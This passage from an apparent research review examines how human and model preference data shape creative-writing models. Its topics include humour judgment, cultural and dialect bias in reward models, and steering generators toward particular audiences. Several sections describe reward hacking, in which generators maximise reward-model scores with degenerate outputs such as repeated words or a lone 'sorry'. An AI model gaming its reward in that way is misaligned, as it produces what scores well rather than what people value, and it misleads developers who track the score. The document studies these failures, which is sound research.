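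*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a larger Japanese study, tested how well American models judge humour in another language. It used Oogiri, a comedy game in which players give a funny reply to a prompt. One prompt is about a taxi driver who has "awakened", and a player might reply that the driver offers to make a traffic jam disappear.

The researchers took 200 prompts from two Japanese websites. For each one, they collected human replies with high, average and low vote counts, and replies by GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. As checks, they added a serious reply and a popular reply written for a different prompt. Four native Japanese speakers recruited through a crowdsourcing site rated each reply from 0 to 4 for funniness and five other qualities. The models then rated the replies under the same instructions.

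The correlation between the people's and the models' funniness ratings was 0.17 for Gemini, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for Claude. Disagreement among the human raters might seem an obvious explanation, but their averages followed the websites' votes closely:

| Reply | Human raters | GPT-4.1's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human, many votes | 2.56 | 2.64 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 |
| Human, few votes | 1.23 | 2.46 |
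| Popular reply to a different prompt | 0.68 | 2.41 |
| Written by GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, the paid human raters would score a randomly chosen top reply above a randomly chosen bottom one about 93% of the time. The website's voters and these raters evidently shared some standards. GPT-4.1 barely distinguished the popular replies from the unpopular ones, and it rated its own jokes above the best human jokes. It also rated replies that had nothing to do with the prompt almost as funny as relevant ones, while people scored the unrelated replies lowest of all.

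A developer who used GPT-4.1 instead of Japanese voters would have trained a model on a taste that those voters did not share. The human raters' funniness scores were most closely related to empathy, defined as how easily people could relate to a reply, while GPT-4.1's were most closely related to novelty. An earlier Japanese study by Nakagawa and colleagues, which Sakabe and colleagues cite, identified relevance, clarity and novelty as the most important qualities, so Japanese research has not settled on one account of what makes a reply funny.

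The study had no English comparison, so it cannot show whether cultural distance caused the low correlations. Language models also matched English-speaking players poorly in *Cards Against Humanity*, so they may be weak judges of humour in any language. Having the models and native speakers rate a similar English game by the same method would show how much of the problem is specific to Japanese. The study's models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may judge the replies better.

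### Indian writers and African American English

Cultural bias can also enter before anyone votes, through the texts that people write with a model's help. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects meant to bring out their cultural practices and values. About half, chosen at random, saw suggestions from a language model as they typed, and the rest wrote without help.

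The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Participants were randomly assigned to write with or without the suggestions, so the experiment is good evidence that the suggestions caused this change. The Indian participants also had to work harder than the Americans for a similar gain in productivity.

The experiment is weaker evidence about preference data. A model may write in a Western style because of the text it learned from, before any rater has compared two answers. The experiment also measured what people wrote, not what readers liked, and some Indian readers might prefer the Western version. But it suggests how a bias could grow. If Indian writers use such a model to produce the candidate texts for a later vote, Indian readers will have fewer distinctively Indian texts to choose from. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha also warn that culturally biased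 writing could end up in the training data of future models.

Reward models can also favour one variety of a language over another. Many Black people in the United States and Canada speak African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 pairs of chatbot answers in mainstream American English. They then used a program to translate the prompts and answers into AAL and repeated the test.

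All 17 models became less accurate, by an average of four percentage points, and for 12 of them the drop was too large to attribute to chance. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The model favoured a refusal when the question was in mainstream English but an answer that revealed the PIN when it was in AAL.

Every model gave answers translated into African American Language (AAL) lower scores on average than the originals. This might reflect a bias against AAL or a reaction to awkward translation. The translation rules came from earlier research in which AAL speakers rated translated social media posts only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, although they thought the translations preserved the meaning well.

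Pairs written by people give a more mixed result. Mire and colleagues used reward models to score 2,365 AAL texts, most of them from Twitter, against versions that people had rewritten in mainstream English. Six models gave the mainstream versions significantly higher scores, nine gave the AAL versions significantly higher scores, and two showed no clear preference. Some reward models therefore clearly mark down AAL, but this is not true of reward models in general. This test was also artificial, because the researchers gave the models the texts without prompts.

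Any bias against African American Language (AAL) could matter a good deal for fiction. The narrator of Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, for example, writes in AAL, which gives the novel much of its character. If a developer tuned a generator with a reward model that penalised her grammar, the generator would learn to standardise it.

The translated pairs are nearly the same texts in two varieties of English, but Mire and colleagues kept the original labels and did not ask AAL speakers to choose between the answers. Some of those labels did not come from readers, because the dataset's creators assumed that a stronger model's answer was better than a weaker one's. The four-point drop shows that the reward models applied their standards less consistently when the dialect changed. Finding out whether those standards are right for AAL speakers would require new votes from them.

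## Whether generated writing takes on the taste of the raters

A developer with a working reward model still has to tune a generator on it. Tuning can greatly amplify the raters' taste or fail to transfer it to the generated writing at all.

### From a slight preference to a habit

The ideal generator for RLHF and DPO multiplies each text's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the text's reward, and rescales. A smaller β lets it move further from the original model. If the original model writes captions x and y equally often and raters prefer x 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives x a reward 0.405 higher than y's. With β = 0.1, the ideal generator writes x about exp(0.405 / 0.1) = 58 times as often as y, or about 98% of the time.

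In other words, tuning raises the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 to the power 1/β.

| β | Odds of writing x rather than y | Share of x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% |

At β = 1, the generator reproduces the raters' split. At β = 0.1, it hardly ever produces y, even though 40% of raters prefer it.

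An unrepresentative rater pool does more damage for the same reason. In the earlier example of two audiences, caption x wins 60% of the votes if audience A supplies 80% of them, and 45% if the audiences vote in equal numbers. With β = 0.1, the generator writes x 98% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second, so a 15-point difference in the votes becomes an 86-point difference in how often the generator writes x.

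How often the tuned model writes x also depends on how often the original model did. If the original wrote x once for every 999 times it wrote y, the same tuning raises x's share to only about 5%. A kind of joke that the model almost never attempts can therefore stay rare even though raters like it.

### Why training departs from the formula

The formula assumes that the generator can set the probability of every text separately and that training continues until no improvement is possible. A real generator uses the same parameters for all texts, so making one caption more likely also changes the probability of others that share its wording. Training stops after a limited number of steps and samples only a tiny fraction of possible texts. The reward model may also be wrong about texts unlike those its raters compared.

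*Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (Lange, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, shows how far results can depart from the formula. Lange tuned a generator of cartoon captions and, in one test, removed the penalty for moving away from the original model. By the formula, a generator without that penalty should write only the highest-scoring caption. Instead, its captions tied with those from before this stage of tuning in 70% to 77% of cases. In a related test, 71% to 74% of the captions were word for word the same. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, limited the change.

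DPO also did little in *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), even though the same language model supplied the preferences and judged the results. Larger models wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked them. A small generator first learned to reproduce the top ten jokes for each prompt. DPO then trained it on pairs of one top-five and one bottom-five joke. When Llama compared jokes for 400 new prompts, the generator's rating was 1128 before DPO and 1124 after it. The generator may already have learned most of what it could from Llama's rankings by imitating the top ten jokes. People also judged 60 comparisons, but these covered 12 different questions, with about five comparisons for each.

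### Captions tuned on the contest's votes

The best-known attempt to tune a generator on readers' votes is now dated. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used the *New Yorker* ratings to tune Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. They held back 91 cartoons, had each version of the model write ten captions for each cartoon, and compared these with ten captions by human entrants. For best-of-N sampling, the model wrote 50 captions and they kept the ten that the reward model scored highest.

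They ran two kinds of comparison. In the overall comparison, GPT-4 Turbo received a description of the cartoon and chose the funnier group of ten captions. In the best-caption comparison, GPT-4o received the drawing, picked the funniest caption from each group and chose between the two. The table shows how often the generated captions beat the voters' top ten. The last column measures how much the ten captions for a cartoon differ in meaning, and higher figures mean more variety.

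| Version of Mistral 7B | Overall win rate | Best-caption win rate | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 4.95% | 1.65% | 0.53 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.85% | 0.55% | 0.58 |
| Best-of-N sampling | 6.59% | 1.65% | 0.49 |
| RLHF | 8.79% | 2.20% | 0.60 |
| DPO | 9.34% | 10.44% | 0.71 |
| Human top ten | – | – | 0.75 |

With only 91 cartoons, DPO's overall gain amounts to about four more wins, which chance could easily produce. Its best-caption gain, about eight more wins, is harder to attribute to chance. Both figures probably overstate how well the tuned versions did, because Zhang and colleagues used the same GPT-4 comparisons to decide which settings and stage of training to report.

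Supervised fine-tuning made the captions worse on both measures. Zhang and colleagues blame the training examples, which came from each contest's top 1,000 captions, most of which were not very funny. They still fine-tuned the model before DPO because this step teaches it what a caption looks like.

DPO brought the variety of the generator's captions close to that of the human entries, despite a common worry that tuning on votes makes a generator repetitive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the preferred captions in its training pairs came from many different people and made many different jokes. Best-of-N sampling did reduce variety, because the reward model kept choosing similar captions.

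For example, for a cartoon of aliens lost in a shopping mall, the untuned model wrote "When your GPS leads you to the wrong galaxy," which sounds like an internet meme. In the DPO version's caption, the speaker had thought that nobody else could pronounce the name of the clothing chain H&M. One alien could say this to another, as in a typical *New Yorker* caption, though the joke is hard to find. The generator seems to have learned the form that the contest rewards, but supervised fine-tuning may have taught it that form without any votes.

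### Different verdicts from GPT-4 and from people

GPT-4 models decided all these wins, and the magazine's voters never saw the tuned captions. The two judges were reasonable substitutes for the voters on human captions, distinguishing a contest's top ten from the captions ranked 1,000–1,009 in 77.5% of overall comparisons and 70.5% of best-caption comparisons. Their judgments of machine-written captions are less trustworthy, because language models' ratings of jokes match one another far more than they match people's ratings.

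Zhang and colleagues asked six Prolific workers and the magazine's former cartoon editor to evaluate captions by Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the overall comparison. The evaluators compared whole groups of ten captions.

| Judge | Preferred Claude's captions to the human top ten |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, overall | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o, best caption | 40.1% |
| Crowd workers | 35.4% |
| Former cartoon editor | 1.6% |

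On the same kind of comparison, GPT-4 Turbo favoured Claude's captions 19 points more often than the workers did. The editor objected that the machine captions were wordy and poorly phrased. Nobody had tuned Claude on the contest's votes, so these figures are evidence about the judges, not about tuning. They suggest that Mistral's win rates would have been lower with human judges, and perhaps that GPT-4 overlooks wordy, poor phrasing, which matters a great deal in a one-line joke.

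The experiment leaves open the main question, whether the tuned captions had taken on the voters' taste. Answering it would have required putting the captions on the voting page with the human entries.

### New readers for a caption generator

Lange came closer to such a test by showing new readers captions from a tuned model. Lange first trained a reward model on the contest's ratings, and it picked the voters' favourite in 65% of pairs from cartoons it had not seen. A small Qwen3 language model was then trained to imitate the top 10% of captions in each contest. Finally, Lange used reinforcement learning to reward captions that scored well with the reward model and were surprising and relevant to the cartoon.

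Forty-six readers ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons, making 920 rankings. One was a human caption from the contest's top 10%, one came from the generator before reinforcement learning, and one came from the generator after it. Readers put the human caption first 66.4% of the time, the earlier generator's 18.9% and the later generator's 14.7%. In a direct comparison, they preferred the earlier generator's caption to the later one's 51.8% of the time, which is consistent with no difference.

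Reinforcement learning had barely changed the captions, so the readers had little chance to find an improvement, and they found none. The result is better evidence about the contest's taste than about the effect of tuning. The readers had an average age of 26 and lived mostly in western and northern Europe. They preferred the voters' favourites to the machine captions at least three times out of four, so they share the voters' taste at least enough to reject weak jokes.

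The two audiences also seem to differ. When asked whether every cartoon had at least one funny caption, 26 of 42 readers said no. For one cartoon, the human caption was "The turnoff to the Salt Lake is in Utah. This is Kansas." Readers hardly agreed on which caption was best for that cartoon. The joke depends on knowing that drivers test rocket-powered vehicles on salt flats. Lange thinks some readers lacked this knowledge, which is plausible, though the survey had no question about it.

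Unlike the readers, the reward model scored the machine captions above human ones in about 60% of comparisons, though its human captions were an ordinary sample and not just the top 10%. For a cartoon of hunters camped on a mammoth's back, voters preferred "Pachydermatologists" to "I prefer it to the spray," but the reward model scored the second caption higher. It also gave lower scores to captions containing the @ symbol, which often marked an entrant's name. A generator tuned on this model would learn some habits that voters did not reward.

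### High scores for text that nobody likes

Reward hacking occurs when a generator produces text that scores well with the reward model although no audience likes it. Lange produced a clear case by raising the learning rate a hundredfold. With the reward model's score as the only goal, the average score rose from 0.85 to 1.09, but the generator wrote the same text for all 44 test cartoons. Runs that failed this way produced outputs such as only "sorry", the word "myth" over and over, blank space, and "Looks more like an miracle than an miracle." The reward model scored such texts higher than the varied, readable captions the generator had written before.

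Zhang and colleagues saw a slower decline when they trained Mistral with RLHF. The table tracks the reward model's average score and the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the generator's captions to ten human captions from the middle of the contest's ranking.

| Training step | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.026 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.019 | 16% |
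| 30 | 0.131 | 10% |
| 40 | 0.136 | 6% |
| 50 | 0.259 | 5% |

The reward kept rising long after the win rate began to fall, so a developer who tracked only the reward would have stopped at the worst version in the table. The published RLHF results come from step 10. Because the win rate is based on GPT-4 Turbo's judgments, the table shows only that those judgments and the reward model's scores diverged. The reward model is more likely to be wrong, because training for a higher reward favors outputs that it overrates.

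Audience bias and reward hacking can both produce text that readers dislike, but they need different remedies. With audience bias, the reward model correctly predicts that its raters would enjoy the text, but the intended readers have other tastes. With reward hacking, the model mispredicts what its raters would enjoy. A developer can tell the two apart by showing the generator's new texts to intended readers and to new raters from the same pool. If only the raters like the texts, the problem is audience bias. If neither group does, it is probably reward hacking.

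More votes from the same pool can reduce reward hacking if people vote on the generator's current output, but they can't reduce audience bias. Any contest voter would mark "sorry" as unfunny, and a reward model trained on those votes would learn to do the same. Audience bias may also be harder to notice, because the writing looks good to anyone who shares the raters' taste.

Lange tried a simpler fix by adding invented bad captions, such as empty lines and repeated words, to the reward model's training data. The model learned to recognise the invented captions almost perfectly, but its accuracy on pairs of human captions fell from 81% to 62%, and some meaningless text still outscored real captions.

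### Stories tuned on a forum's votes

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran the largest recent experiment with stories. Their only human judgments were the upvotes in LitBench, which pairs stories from r/WritingPrompts that differ in upvotes. They trained a large reference judge on 21,000 of these pairs, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges to imitate it and used each one to tune a generator. At every step, the generator wrote two stories for a prompt, a small judge chose one, and DPO made stories like the chosen one more likely.

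The generators moved towards what the reference judge likes. In one series of runs, Raychev and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.002, which gave the generator more freedom to change. Its best rating from the reference judge rose from about 380 to 1,122, a gap that means the judge would prefer the higher-rated generator's stories about 99% of the time. The overall rise fits the formula, although the ratings did not rise at every step.

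Judges that better predicted the reference judge's choices did not necessarily tune better generators. Judges that reasoned in writing before choosing were more accurate on pairs of human stories than judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, generators tuned with the direct-answer judges reached higher ratings. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy tuned a better generator than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy. A tuned generator's stories differ from those the judges trained on, so accuracy on human stories can be a poor guide to accuracy during tuning.

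One run shows the pattern of reward hacking. Between steps 320 and 460, a generator's rating from its own small judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. The reference ratings imply that the earlier version's stories would beat the later version's about 85% of the time. It is unknown whether readers of the forum would also have preferred the earlier stories.

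Even the stories that the reference judge liked could be uniform. In one successful run, 94% opened with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot penalize an opening for appearing in hundreds of other stories, and neither can a person voting on a single pair. At β = 0.02, the usual setting in these experiments, the formula implies that an opening preferred 52% of the time would appear in 98% of stories. Raychev and colleagues did not trace the cause, so the opening may reflect a slight preference among the forum's voters or only a quirk of the judges.

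No new readers evaluated these stories. In a small follow-up, a different, larger language model compared 80 pairs of stories from generators tuned with the two kinds of judge. It preferred the story from the generator tuned with a simpler judge 42 times, which is too close to half to confirm the simpler judges' advantage. Raychev and colleagues describe their findings as results about a learned judge, not about quality as people see it.

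### Stories tuned on screenwriters' choices

In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Alibaba, readers did judge the results. The study's generator continues a story from an outline, character profiles and a summary of the plot so far. Professional screenwriters had compared more than 4,000 pairs of continuations, and their choices helped train a reward model that writes out reasons before choosing.

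On 500 further pairs, the reward model agreed with screenwriters' judgments 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a standard reward model. Li and colleagues then used their reward model to tune a generator, and human evaluators compared its stories with those of other systems on 300 new prompts.

| Compared with | Tuned generator preferred | Tie | Other preferred |
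|---|---|---|---|
| Same generator before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Generator tuned on a standard reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The fine-tuning on single authors' books showed that imitation can improve a generator without any votes. But both generators in the first row had already learned from about 5,000 excerpts of published novels, so the gain must come from reinforcement learning. In a further comparison, Li and colleagues changed only the reward model. Evaluators preferred stories from the generator tuned with the more accurate reward model 62.7% of the time. Of the tuning experiments discussed here, this is the best evidence that a better model of some raters' choices leads to writing that people like more.

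It is less clear whose taste the stories reflect. Li and colleagues do not say how many evaluators there were, who they were, or whether they included the screenwriters who had supplied the preferences. The experiment shows that the generator learned its raters' taste if the evaluators were those same screenwriters, or that screenwriters' taste pleases a wider audience if the evaluators were ordinary readers.

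The reward model also learned partly from other language models, because Li and colleagues supplemented the screenwriters' choices with pairs on which several models, including Gemini and Claude, agreed. The main text describes a mixture of human and machine judgments, but an appendix attributes the preference data to machine annotation and then also mentions human judgments, so the proportions are unclear. Some of the taste in the stories therefore comes from the models. Part of the gain may not concern taste, because the reward model also rewards continuations that follow the outline and keep the characters consistent.

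### Familiar phrasing and favourite words

Raters can pass on habits that they don't know they have. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), a paper on why tuned models give such similar answers, argues that people tend to prefer familiar text. It describes the reward for a text x as

r(x) = q(x) + α × ln p(x)

Here q(x) is the quality raters would see in the text apart from its familiarity, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives it, and α measures how strongly raters prefer typical text. The paper found this preference in people's ratings of chatbot answers, even between equally correct answers.

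Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal generator makes each text's tuned probability proportional to

p(x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(x)/β)

If raters do not prefer familiar text, α is 0 and the exponent on p(x) is 1. Any positive α raises the exponent, which shifts probability from rare texts to common ones. Suppose the original model uses one opening three times as often as another, and raters consider them equally good. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the tuned generator uses the common opening nine times as often. If α is five times β, the exponent is 6 and the ratio becomes 729 to 1.

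This could explain much of the sameness in tuned models' writing, even if no group of raters asked for it. It may still be a form of audience bias, because readers differ in how much familiarity they want. The MFA-trained writers in the imitation study, for instance, complained about stock phrases that general readers accepted. If crowd workers share a preference for the familiar, it could make a model's writing duller for readers with those writers' standards.

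Single words can spread in the same way. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied language models' overuse of words such as "delve" and "intricate". They looked for words that Meta's Llama uses more after it is tuned on human feedback. They then asked people to choose between versions of a text with and without such words, and the participants systematically preferred the versions with them.

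This evidence links a preference to a change in the writing more directly than the caption and story experiments do. The link is still incomplete, because the participants were not the raters whose feedback was used to train Llama, and the texts were scientific abstracts. Generated fiction overuses different words, which may not have spread for the same reason.

Juzek and Ward point out that the workers who supply feedback and the models' users may expect different things from a text. The two groups also see words in different circumstances, so a worker who reads "intricate" in one paragraph may find it elegant, while a user who has seen it in a hundred machine-written texts may be tired of it.

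## Whether a model can be pointed at a different audience

A developer whose model suits one audience may want it to serve another. The easiest way is to describe the new readers in a prompt, which requires no data from them. Other methods require texts that the new readers have accepted, votes labeled with the voter's community, or votes the developer can trace to individual raters.

### Describing the audience in words

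Persona prompting barely helped GPT-4o predict the caption contest's voters, and it seems to do little for reward models either. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven publicly available reward models to score every possible answer to multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. The study converted each answer's reward r into a share by dividing exp(r) by the sum of exp(r) over all the answers, then compared these shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

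Some models matched people's answers much better than others did, but the order of groups from best matched to worst tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models' answers were closest to those of Southerners with less formal education, and further from those of some religious groups and people with more extreme politics.

Elle then tested three kinds of prompt: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question about the group with the answer filled in. Across 180 groups, the prompts had only small effects, and most models matched a group better without them.

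The questions were about opinions, so the study doesn't show how the models score stories or jokes. It may also be a harsh test of personas, because developers train reward models to score answers, not to follow instructions about who is judging. A model that gives every answer nearly the same reward will produce an even split, which can resemble a divided public without reflecting anyone's views. Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024.

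Descriptions do a little better with general-purpose language models. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities, half from each community's most popular 5% and half from its bottom 70%. GPT-4o classified 58% of comments correctly from their text alone, 61% with the community's name and description, and 62% when it also saw the comment being answered. Google's Gemma 3, a far smaller model, reached 71% with the same information after training on the communities' votes.

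GPT-4o often rejected short, witty or mildly profane comments as low effort, and it missed in-jokes in the gaming forums. With the simplest prompts, language models rejected more than 80% of the popular comments. This was probably partly because the question asked whether a comment was in the top 5%. Half the test comments were, but a model that assumed only 5% of them were would nearly always answer no.

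Longer descriptions of the audience help somewhat. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) gave 17 models a profile of a Reddit community, a post and about four real replies. The best model picked the community's favourite reply 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Accuracy rose when the profile contained conversations instead of a summary.

### Life stories for the caption contest

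A persona can also be an invented life story. In *Anamnesis*, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) built a survey tool with 34,907 life stories, which language models wrote by answering questions from a long biographical interview. They tested it on 49 *New Yorker* cartoons, each with a winning and a losing caption. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose between the two captions 20 times per cartoon with life stories in its prompts, and 20 times with short demographic descriptions.

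| Measure | Short descriptions | Life stories |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoons where most choices favoured the winner | 51.0% | 59.2% |
| Average share of choices for the winner | 52.0% | 59.8% |

The first row amounts to 25 and 29 cartoons out of 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second row uses more of the data, and its gain of 7.8 points has a 95% confidence interval of 3.2 to 12.8, so the life stories probably improved the model's choices.

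It's less clear that they did so by representing the contest's voters. Yu and colleagues describe no step that matched the life stories to the voters, and nobody has published the voters' characteristics. The longer prompts may have just made the model's choices more varied or more thoughtful. To test this, researchers could give the model life stories of people unlikely to read the magazine. If those worked equally well, the gain would have nothing to do with the audience. The study also didn't test the model without a persona, so we can't tell whether the short descriptions made it worse.

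All the general-purpose models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may contain more information about particular communities, but someone writing a description of an audience can still include only what they know about it.

### Using texts that a community accepts

Some communities have plenty of writing but no votes that a developer can use. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, inferred such communities' preferences from what their members already post. The method represents each text as a point, with similar texts close together. For a new post, it finds the 150 most similar earlier posts, and a candidate reply scores well if it falls where the replies to those posts are crowded together. DPO can then train a generator on pairs of high- and low-scoring replies.

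This method performed well for one that uses no votes. On seven Reddit forums with known votes, it picked the preferred reply 57% to 72% of the time, compared with 65% to 80% for a reward model trained on votes. On r/AskScienceFiction, where people answer questions about fictional worlds, the figures were 65% and 72%.

In this test, however, the earlier replies included both popular and unpopular ones, so the score measures how typical a reply is for the forum, which isn't quite the same as how much people like it. This could be a serious drawback for comedy and fiction, because rewarding a generator for resembling the usual posts does little to encourage surprising writing. Gerard and Volkova also caution that people can accept a text without endorsing it, and that the posts that survive on a forum reflect the members most able or willing to take part.

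### Labeling votes by community

If a developer has votes from several communities, the simplest change is to label each vote with its community and include that label in the model's input. In the earlier example of two audiences, the model can then learn a separate reward gap for each audience instead of one average that suits neither.

Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, pointed a model at different audiences by putting the subreddit's name before each question during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Their dataset has 1.37 million pairs of answers from 187 subreddits about science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. The preferred answer in each pair had at least twice as many upvotes as the other, despite being posted later.

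Adding the subreddit label to a reward model raised its accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the subject. The effect on generators was larger. In one test, GPT-4 compared answers from a generator tuned with labels and one tuned without them, and predicted which would get more upvotes in the subreddit. In a second test, the generator tuned with labels answered each question twice, once with the correct subreddit name and once with a random one from the same subject area.

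| Subject | Labeled generator beats unlabeled one | Wrong label beats right label |
|---|---|---|
| History | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Finance | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 46.1% |

Answers generated with the wrong label lost in every subject, which is good evidence that the generator had learned something about each community and was not just benefiting from a longer prompt. But Goyal and colleagues found that GPT-4o did only a little better than guessing at predicting which comments a subreddit would value, so the GPT-4 judge may have rewarded answers that fitted its own assumptions about a community.

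Human annotators also preferred the labeled generator. Three annotators judged each of 239 pairs of answers for eight subreddits. They chose the labeled generator in 46.5% of judgments and the unlabeled one in 37.1%, and called the rest ties. That lead is about twice its standard error after accounting for the three annotators judging the same answers. It was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, while the results for history were mixed. Most annotators had at least occasionally used the subreddit they were judging for, but their judgments were predictions of how its users would vote, not actual votes.

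The gains are modest partly because a question often reveals where someone asked it. Kumar and colleagues found that the label helped less when a program could identify the subreddit from the question. A request for a joke about cats reveals little about its audience, so labels might matter more for creative writing, which their dataset doesn't cover.

### What the community seems to value

A community label lets a model treat two communities differently but doesn't show a developer how they differ. In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) tried to make the differences visible using 19 attributes. Nine concern style, such as humour, sarcasm and formality, and ten are values, such as tradition and achievement. A large language model rewrote Reddit comments to have more or less of one attribute while keeping the rest of the meaning. Small models learned to recognise each attribute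 from these rewrites, and a preference model then learned how much weight to give each attribute in each community.

Across 45 subreddits, the finished model picked the more popular comment 84.9% of the time, compared with 57.9% for prompted GPT-4o and 83.7% for the best earlier method. The same model without any attributes also scored 83.7%, so most of the improvement over GPT-4o came from training on the communities' votes.

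The attributes helped more on r/humor, where the style attributes raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and the value attributes raised it only to 88.6%. The votes are on comments under humorous posts, some of which aren't jokes. In one example, the community preferred a pun on Genghis Khan's name to a complaint that the post wasn't funny, and a model could predict that with little ability to judge humour.

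The weights also suggest what each forum rewards, such as long answers on r/AskHistorians and sarcasm on r/MaliciousCompliance. A developer could use them to decide what to check with new readers. They are less reliable as explanations. On r/AskHistorians, the correlation between length and popularity was only 0.12.

A community's votes can also go out of date quickly. Li and colleagues trained a model on data from 2022, and its accuracy fell to 69.3% on data from January 2023. Tastes are unlikely to have changed that much so quickly, so the model had probably also learned patterns tied to particular topics or events.

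Separate training for each community may add little. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, the best model trained on all 15 communities together had an AUC of 0.73, and separate versions for each community averaged 0.74. Simpler models gained up to 0.04 from separate training. Along with the small gains from labels in *COMPO*'s reward models, this suggests that a developer should first get some votes from readers like the intended ones, and consider dividing the votes by community later. Communities with directly opposed tastes would be an exception.

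### Changing how the votes are combined

A developer who knows which audience cast each vote can also reweight the votes. In the earlier pool, where audience A supplied 80% of the votes, counting each of audience B's votes four times gave the two audiences equal weight.

This corrects the balance at the cost of precision. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of unweighted votes is

effective votes = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

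which gives 6,400 for a pool of 10,000 votes. If B had cast only 100 of them, each would have to count 99 times, and the whole dataset would be worth about 400 votes. A few enthusiastic or careless readers in B could then decide what the model learns.

A developer can also use a reward model that predicts a spread of scores, like those of Siththaranjan and colleagues, and rank texts by a low point in the spread instead of the average. This avoids texts that some raters would strongly dislike, and it doesn't require a record of which audience each rater belongs to. But the spread doesn't show who would dislike a text, so this method can make a generator's writing more cautious without pointing it at any particular audience.

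Halpern and colleagues describe a more direct approach, in which developers group raters by their demographics or choices and fit a reward to each group. Other methods treat each person's reward as a mixture of a few shared rewards, so a handful of that person's choices is enough to estimate the mixture.

A single generator for all the groups still needs a rule for settling their disagreements. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed choosing the generator that maximises

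(average reward of the worst-served group) − β × (distance from the starting model)

The maxmin rule comes from an egalitarian tradition that judges a society by how its worst-off members fare. A program that applies the rule first sorts the raters into groups. It assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best fits that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats. During tuning, it checks at every step which group the generator serves worst and adjusts the generator to increase that group's reward.

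The researchers also measured how a single reward model affects a minority of raters. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences, and varied the groups' sizes.

| Majority raters per minority rater | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the drop in the reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices occurs by the time the majority is twice as large as the minority. At that point, the model predicts those choices no better than chance.

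The maxmin generator did better for the smaller group and no worse for the larger one. By the smaller group's standards, its answers beat the starting model's 56% to 60% of the time in three experiments, compared with 45% to 46% for generators tuned on a single reward from the ten-to-one pools. But the two groups in the maxmin runs were of equal size, so a fairer comparison is with a single reward learned from equal groups, which scored 52% to 54%. A lead of a few points is weak evidence, because there were only 50 test prompts and GPT-4 acted as both the raters and the judge.

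Chakraborty and colleagues also tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews for a majority that liked positive reviews and a minority that liked short ones. With a single reward, the reviews became positive but stayed long. With the maxmin rule, they became positive and short. This was an easy case because a review can be both, whereas no single story can satisfy both readers who want a twist ending and readers who don't.

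### Three rules and three captions

When tastes conflict, the rule determines which text wins. Suppose audience A makes up 80% of the readers and audience B 20%, and both rate three captions from 0 to 10.

| Caption | A's rating | B's rating | Average over all readers | Average with A and B counted equally | Lower of the two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 1 | **7.4** | 5.0 | 1 |
| y | 3 | 10 | 4.4 | **6.5** | 3 |
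| z | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | **6** |

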